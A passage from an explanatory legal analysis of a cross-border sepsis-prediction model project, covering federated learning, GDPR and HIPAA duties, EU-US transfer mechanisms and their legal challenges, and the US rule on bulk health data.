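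Federated training therefore loses little accuracy compared with pooling, but it may also gain little compared with working alone. In the intensive-care study, a federated model was no better than one that a hospital had trained on all its own data, and local models became competitive at about 3,000 training patients. The sepsis group, with 320,000 patients, might not need partners, while a small rural hospital could benefit a great deal. In the blood-test simulation, however, 24 of the 25 centres improved with federated training, and the weakest centres gained most.

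These projects did not use federation to avoid approval. In *atomCAT2*, a study of anal cancer at 16 centres, each centre obtained its own approval and sent a copy to the coordinator, according to *An international multi-centre study to develop and validate federated learning-based prognostic models*. Three French hospitals relied on the CNIL's MR-004 methodology, informed every patient individually and removed those who opted out. According to their report, *Federated Analysis With Differential Privacy in Oncology Research*, adding noise does not by itself make data anonymous.

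An approval can also expire while training continues. Before every round, the platform built by Zhang and colleagues checks that each hospital's approval is still valid, and it refuses the hospital if anything is missing. It can also sign its record of the decision, which would help with the logging duties under both laws. Such controls are rare. In the team's earlier review of 89 federated health studies, 87 did not verify the identity of participating sites.

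### Whether hospitals still need permission

HIPAA and the GDPR both allow patient data to be shared under conditions, though engineers sometimes present federated learning as the answer to a legal ban. Amin and colleagues, for example, write that the two laws "strictly prohibit direct sharing of patient data". A hospital may still need permission to train a model on its records even if they stay on its own servers.

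The EDPS and the AEPD say that local training on personal data needs a valid legal basis, transparency, data minimisation and security. They also warn against assuming that the updates or the finished model are anonymous. Before the system starts, the controller has to assess whether anyone could extract information about a patient from them. Local training on health data also needs an Article 9 exception.

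In autumn 2022, the Swedish data protection authority, IMY, considered a project in which Region Halland and Sahlgrenska University Hospital wanted to train models locally and combine them to predict which heart-failure patients would return within 30 days. IMY concluded that there appeared to be a legal basis for the local training. But it found that combining the models would disclose personal data between the two providers, because either could attack the combined model and obtain information about the other's patients. Swedish law generally requires patient data to be kept secret, and IMY did not assess whether an exception applied.

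That finding was cautious, because IMY described the attacks as possible but cumbersome, and the GDPR's test excludes means that would take disproportionate effort. But with only two partners, each can isolate the other's contribution, so the risk was higher than in a large federation. IMY said its conclusion might not apply to other forms of federated learning. Valadi and colleagues report that the project was not continued, but that Swedish policy has since become more favourable to such techniques where organisations assess the risks properly.

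The company can have obligations under the GDPR even if it never sees a record, because the CJEU has held that an organisation can be a joint controller without access to the personal data. If the company chooses the purpose, the patients and the data fields for a federated study, it may share responsibility for the training inside each hospital.

HIPAA has no specific rule on federated learning, so its ordinary rules on use and disclosure apply. Training a model locally is a use of PHI and needs a permitted basis, such as health care operations or a waiver of authorization from an institutional review board or privacy board. If a model update contains PHI, sending it to another organization is a disclosure. If an expert determines that the risk of identifying anyone from the updates is very small, the Privacy Rule does not restrict them. Sharing such updates could help hospitals that want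 to improve care together but have too few patients in common to pool PHI for that purpose.

### How much credit the techniques deserve

The AEPD and the EDPS accept that federated learning can support a more favourable view of proportionality in an impact assessment. If ten hospitals each keep their own 40,000 records, a thief who breaks into one gets a tenth of what a central database would have held. Fewer people have access to the records, and the company training the model never receives a file it could reuse for another product. Hogan Lovells' *AI and federated learning* adds that only aggregated updates cross borders, which reduces exposure to the GDPR's rules on international transfers.

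That last benefit depends on the design, because without secure aggregation each hospital's own update may cross the border. The firm also suggests that a patient's withdrawal of consent affects only her local site, but the shared model has already learned from her data and every hospital has a copy. More sites also mean more places to attack, and one badly protected hospital can endanger the whole federation.

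An authority should therefore give a system credit for the disclosures it prevents, not for being called "federated". A project in which thirty hospitals use secure aggregation and have tested the final model against attacks deserves more credit than one in which two hospitals exchange raw model updates.

The good results also make pooling harder to justify under the GDPR's rules on data minimisation and data protection by design. If federated training is as accurate as pooled training, a group that still wants to copy every chart to one place should explain why. It may have a convincing reason, such as needing to read the charts of patients whose sepsis the model missed.

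## One project under both laws

Suppose half of the sepsis project's 400,000 patients come from a hospital in the EU and half from one in the United States, and a software company in Texas trains one model on both sets of charts. The EU hospital has to follow the GDPR, the US hospital has to follow HIPAA, and the company takes on duties under both. The GDPR's rules on transfers also apply because data cross a border, and so may a US national security rule that covers some health data even after de-identification or encryption.

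### Which law binds whom

The GDPR applies to the European hospital under Article 3 because the hospital is established in the EU, even if all its servers are in Texas. HIPAA almost certainly does not apply, because a hospital that bills its own country's health insurer normally sends none of the standardised electronic transactions that would make it a covered entity.

The American hospital is a covered entity under HIPAA. Treating a German tourist does not bring it under the GDPR, because it is not offering her a service in the Union. The GDPR could apply if the hospital monitored her heart remotely after she flew home.

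The company works as the European hospital's processor. The GDPR binds it directly if it has an EU office that takes part in the work. Without one, the GDPR can still apply directly if the company monitors people in the Union. Training on old charts is unlikely to count as monitoring, but running the finished alert on patients in Europe might, because the EDPB's guidelines on Article 3 treat regular reporting on a person's health as monitoring. If Article 3 does not apply to the company, the hospital must still impose many of the same duties by contract.

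Under HIPAA, the company's role depends on the purpose of the training. The European hospital will probably rely on its national research law, so the project has to aim at general knowledge about sepsis. The American hospital would then struggle to describe the same project as health care operations. If the project is research, HHS does not treat the company as a business associate for the training, even if the hospital pays for it. The company's main duties then come from its data use agreement. It is still a business associate for other work, such as preparing the limited data set or running the alert on the wards.

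Both laws can also apply to the same records. If doctors at the European hospital open American charts to learn why the model missed a case, the GDPR applies to that work, because its territorial scope under Article 3 does not depend on where the patients live. Those Americans have GDPR rights against the European hospital that they do not have against their own hospital.

### How records may leave the EU

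HIPAA has no separate rules on sending records abroad. The GDPR's transfer rules, in Chapter V, come on top of its ordinary requirements. Remote access counts as a transfer, so a server in Frankfurt does not avoid them if an engineer in Texas can open the charts. The hospital has three options:

- **Adequacy, Article 45:** The Commission has decided that a country, or a group of organisations in it, protects personal data to an essentially equivalent standard.
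- **Appropriate safeguards, Article 46:** The two sides usually sign standard contractual clauses, which the Commission has approved.
- **Derogations, Article 49:** These cover specific situations, such as a patient's explicit consent to the transfer, and suit regular shipments of 200,000 charts badly.

The Commission's adequacy decision of 10 July 2023 for the United States covers only organisations in the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, which certify every year that they follow its principles. More than 3,700 had joined by November 2026, according to *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026).

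The EDPB's *EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework F.A.Q. for European businesses* (2026) explains that only organisations that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) or the Department of Transportation can investigate may join the framework. This excludes non-profit organisations and insurers outside those agencies' jurisdiction. The Texan company can probably join, but the American hospital may be unable to if it is a non-profit, as many are. The European hospital would then need standard contractual clauses to send the American hospital charts, or the finished model if it contains personal data.

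Before relying on the Framework, the European hospital must check the US Commerce Department's public list to confirm that the company's certification is active, covers the data and includes any subsidiary that will receive them. The hospital must also tell patients who will receive their data and that the transfer relies on the Framework.

The Framework covers only exports from the European Economic Area. A Canadian app developer that is subject to the GDPR because it has users in France cannot use the Framework to send those users' data from Canada to Texas, according to a footnote in the EDPB's *Information note on data transfers under the GDPR to the United States* (2023).

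### Challenges to the Framework

The CJEU struck down two earlier EU-US data-transfer arrangements, in 2015 and 2020. Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the third. The court dismissed his case in September 2025 (Armangau, 2025, *EU court upholds smooth transfer of data from Europe to US*).

Latombe appealed to the CJEU on 31 October 2025. The notice of the appeal, *Case C-703/25 P* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025), lists four grounds. Two concern the Data Protection Review Court, the American body that hears Europeans' complaints about surveillance. He argues that the rules on appointing and dismissing its judges do not secure its independence, and that it is not a tribunal established by law. The other two concern the bulk collection of data without prior authorisation and the US president's power to change the objectives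 of that collection in secret. The appeal was still pending on 19 November 2026.

The Framework also faces a newer problem because the US Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter*, on 29 June 2026, that the president may dismiss FTC commissioners without cause. In *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*, noyb counts 259 references to the FTC in the Commission's decision and calls on the Commission to withdraw the decision. The EDPB's chair, Talus (2026), asked the Commission in *US Supreme Court judgment Trump v. Slaughter* to assess whether the ruling affects the Framework.

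American and Commission officials told a conference in November that it does not. Duball reports that Alex Greenstein, the American official, said the FTC can still enforce companies' promises and other bodies can resolve complaints before they reach the FTC. *No, Trump v. Slaughter does not undo the EU-US data transfer redress* (Propp and Swire, 2026) defends the separate mechanism for surveillance complaints.

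Greenstein's answer does not resolve the main objection. Article 45 requires the Commission to consider whether the other country has an independent supervisory authority, and an agency can enforce its rules diligently even if its members are easy to dismiss. But the adequacy decision stays valid until the Commission withdraws it or the CJEU annuls it, so the European hospital can use the Framework today.

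### Standard contractual clauses as a fallback

A prudent hospital also signs the standard contractual clauses. The parties may add terms that do not contradict the clauses, but changing the clauses themselves requires authorisation from the supervisory authority. A contract cannot bind the American government, so the hospital must assess whether American law or practice would stop the clauses from protecting the data. If so, the hospital must add further safeguards or not send the data to the United States.

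If the Framework fails because the FTC is no longer independent, the clauses are a good fallback. They rely on other institutions for oversight, according to Louisa Klingvall, the Commission official at the November conference. They would help less if the CJEU accepted Latombe's arguments about surveillance. American safeguards against surveillance apply whichever transfer tool a hospital uses, and under the EDPB's 2023 note, exporters should take the Commission's assessment of those safeguards into account. If the court rejected that assessment, a hospital using the clauses could no longer rely on it.

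### Encryption against foreign governments

The EDPB's *Recommendations 01/2020 on measures that supplement transfer tools* (2021) consider what an exporter can do when the recipient's government has excessive powers to obtain data. Encryption is effective for storage. The European hospital may keep a backup with an American cloud provider if it encrypts the files before sending them and either keeps the keys itself or leaves them with a trusted body in Europe or a country with equivalent protection. The encryption must also stay secure for as long as the data need protecting, because an intelligence agency could copy the files now and decrypt them with better computers in twenty years.

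Ordinary model training requires data that the recipient can read. The EDPB could not envisage any technical measure that would effectively protect such data if excessive government powers apply to the transfer in practice. Encrypting the connection and the disks is not enough if the recipient has the keys, because the authorities may be able to demand them.

This finding applies only to data that the exporter has not pseudonymised to the EDPB's standard. The board accepts pseudonymised research data if the table of codes stays in Europe and the exporter has shown that the foreign authorities could not identify anyone, even with other information they are likely to hold. A table of lactate levels and heart rates might pass that test, but nurses' notes probably would not, because de-identification software misses some names. Splitting the data between processors in different countries, as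 in multi-party computation, can also be effective if their governments do not cooperate to reassemble the data.

As long as the Framework is valid and the company's certification is active, the finding does not stop the company from training on readable European charts. An exporter relying on an adequacy decision must monitor whether the decision remains valid, but does not need extra measures to compensate for American surveillance law. Articles 25 and 32 still require it to protect the charts against ordinary risks such as theft.

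The finding could matter again if the CJEU rejects the Commission's assessment of American law, or if the company decides to use annotators in a third country that has no adequacy decision and gives its authorities excessive powers. The European hospital can prepare for both by keeping the table of codes in Europe from the start and reserving the right to approve every subcontractor.

### The American rule on bulk health data

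The United States also restricts some data exports, to keep hostile governments from obtaining information on Americans. The Department of Justice's *Access To U.S. Sensitive Personal Data And Government-Related Data* (2025) took effect on 8 April 2025. It restricts access by the governments of six "countries of concern" (China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela) and by "covered persons". Covered persons include companies based in those countries or with at least half their ownership there, those companies' foreign staff, and foreigners who live mainly in one of the six countries. A Chinese citizen living in Texas is not a covered person unless the Attorney General designates her as one.

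The rule applies to health data on more than 10,000 people, or genomic data on more than 100, even if the data is de-identified, anonymised or encrypted. Deals between the same two parties within 12 months are added together, so four batches of 3,000 charts exceed the limit. HIPAA lets the American hospital sell de-identified charts to anyone, but this rule bars it from selling them in bulk to a Chinese drug company.

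Other plans for the American charts would have these results:

- The company hires an annotation firm in Shenzhen, or employs an engineer who lives there. The rule allows this only with prescribed security measures, and prohibits it if the data include bulk genomic data.
- A researcher shares the charts with a colleague at a Chinese university, and no money or other benefit changes hands. The rule does not treat this as a data sale.
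- The Chinese university pays the researcher a grant that requires her to share the charts. The rule treats this as a prohibited sale.
- The company licenses a model to a Chinese firm, knowing that the model can reproduce patients' charts. This is probably a prohibited sale as well, because one of the department's examples concerns a chatbot with the same flaw.

According to Healthcare Law Insights' *Department of Justice Bulk Sensitive Personal Data Transfer Rule* (2026), the security measures include masking data, encrypting it and keeping the keys away from covered persons. An annotation firm that has to read whole charts would find these measures hard to meet. The rule exempts clinical investigations and drug and device approvals under strict conditions. The maximum civil penalty is $377,700 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, so an unlawful $1 million sale could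 bring a $2 million penalty.

The department gives encryption less weight than the EDPB does. In another of its examples, a cloud provider employs IT staff in a country of concern who can access a clinic's genomic files only in encrypted form. The rule still prohibits the provider from employing them.

The rule protects Americans, so it does not cover most of the European hospital's patients. It can still affect the hospital's contracts, because an American organisation that sells or licenses bulk data to any foreign buyer must forbid the buyer from passing the data on to a country of concern or a covered person.

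### The project step by step

The table covers the case where both hospitals treat the training as research, the company is the European hospital's processor, and the American hospital supplies a limited data set.

| Step | European hospital | American hospital | Does the stricter rule satisfy both laws? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | Use national research law, with a legal basis, an impact assessment and notice to patients; choose a transfer tool | Sign a data use agreement | No. Each hospital needs its own permission |
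| Identifiers | Replace names with codes and keep the table of codes in Europe | Remove the sixteen direct identifiers | Mostly, if both hospitals do both, but the charts remain personal data and PHI |
| Encryption | Encrypt every copy and hold the master key | Encrypt every copy by a method that HHS recognises | Yes, if each hospital does both |
| Logs | Record every job and every chart a person opens; justify the retention period | Record the same events; keep entries for six years to be safe | Yes for the content, no for retention |
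| Breach clock | Tell the authority within 72 hours unless risk is unlikely; tell patients if the risk is high | Tell patients and HHS within 60 days unless compromise is improbable | No. The tests differ as well as the deadlines |
| Patient requests | Answer requests for access, erasure or an end to the use, normally within a month | Supply a copy of the record within 30 days, or 15 from July 2027; no duty to erase | Partly. The American hospital may offer more than HIPAA requires |
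| Fate of the model | Treat it as personal data until attack tests show otherwise | Treat it as PHI until an expert finds the risk very small | Largely, if a qualified expert runs and documents the tests |

Encryption is the easiest step to handle the same way under both laws, because neither law prevents a hospital from exceeding the minimum. HIPAA's Safe Harbor checklist would be a poor common standard for removing identifiers, because it removes dates needed for the model and may still not satisfy the GDPR.

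If a thief copies the whole training set from the company's cloud in readable form, the European hospital must notify its authority and almost certainly its 200,000 patients. The American hospital may not have to tell anyone under HIPAA, because HHS does not hold a hospital responsible for a breach at a lawful recipient that was not acting as its agent. State law may still require notice. The American hospital can reduce this gap by requiring the company to report any breach within 24 hours and to pay for letters to patients.

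### When one law says keep and the other says erase

The company might want to keep all its project records for six years, which is the cautious reading of HIPAA's documentation rule. If a European patient then asks for erasure, HIPAA is not a sufficient reason to refuse, because the exception for legal obligations in Article 17 of the GDPR covers only duties under EU or member state law. When the contract ends, the company must also return or delete the European data unless EU or member state law requires it to keep them.

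A similar conflict arises if HHS demands records that the company must provide as a business associate, because American law does not release the company from the European hospital's instructions.

The company can avoid most of these conflicts by separating the two hospitals' data stores, logs and keys. It can then keep the American logs for six years and show them to HHS, while the European hospital sets the retention period for its own logs and decides which entries it needs to defend legal claims.

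The shared model cannot be divided in this way. If it retains a European patient's data and she has a right to erasure, the company may have to retrain it, even though American nurses use it too. The two hospitals should therefore agree in advance who pays for retraining, who tests the new version, and how quickly the American wards must replace the old one.
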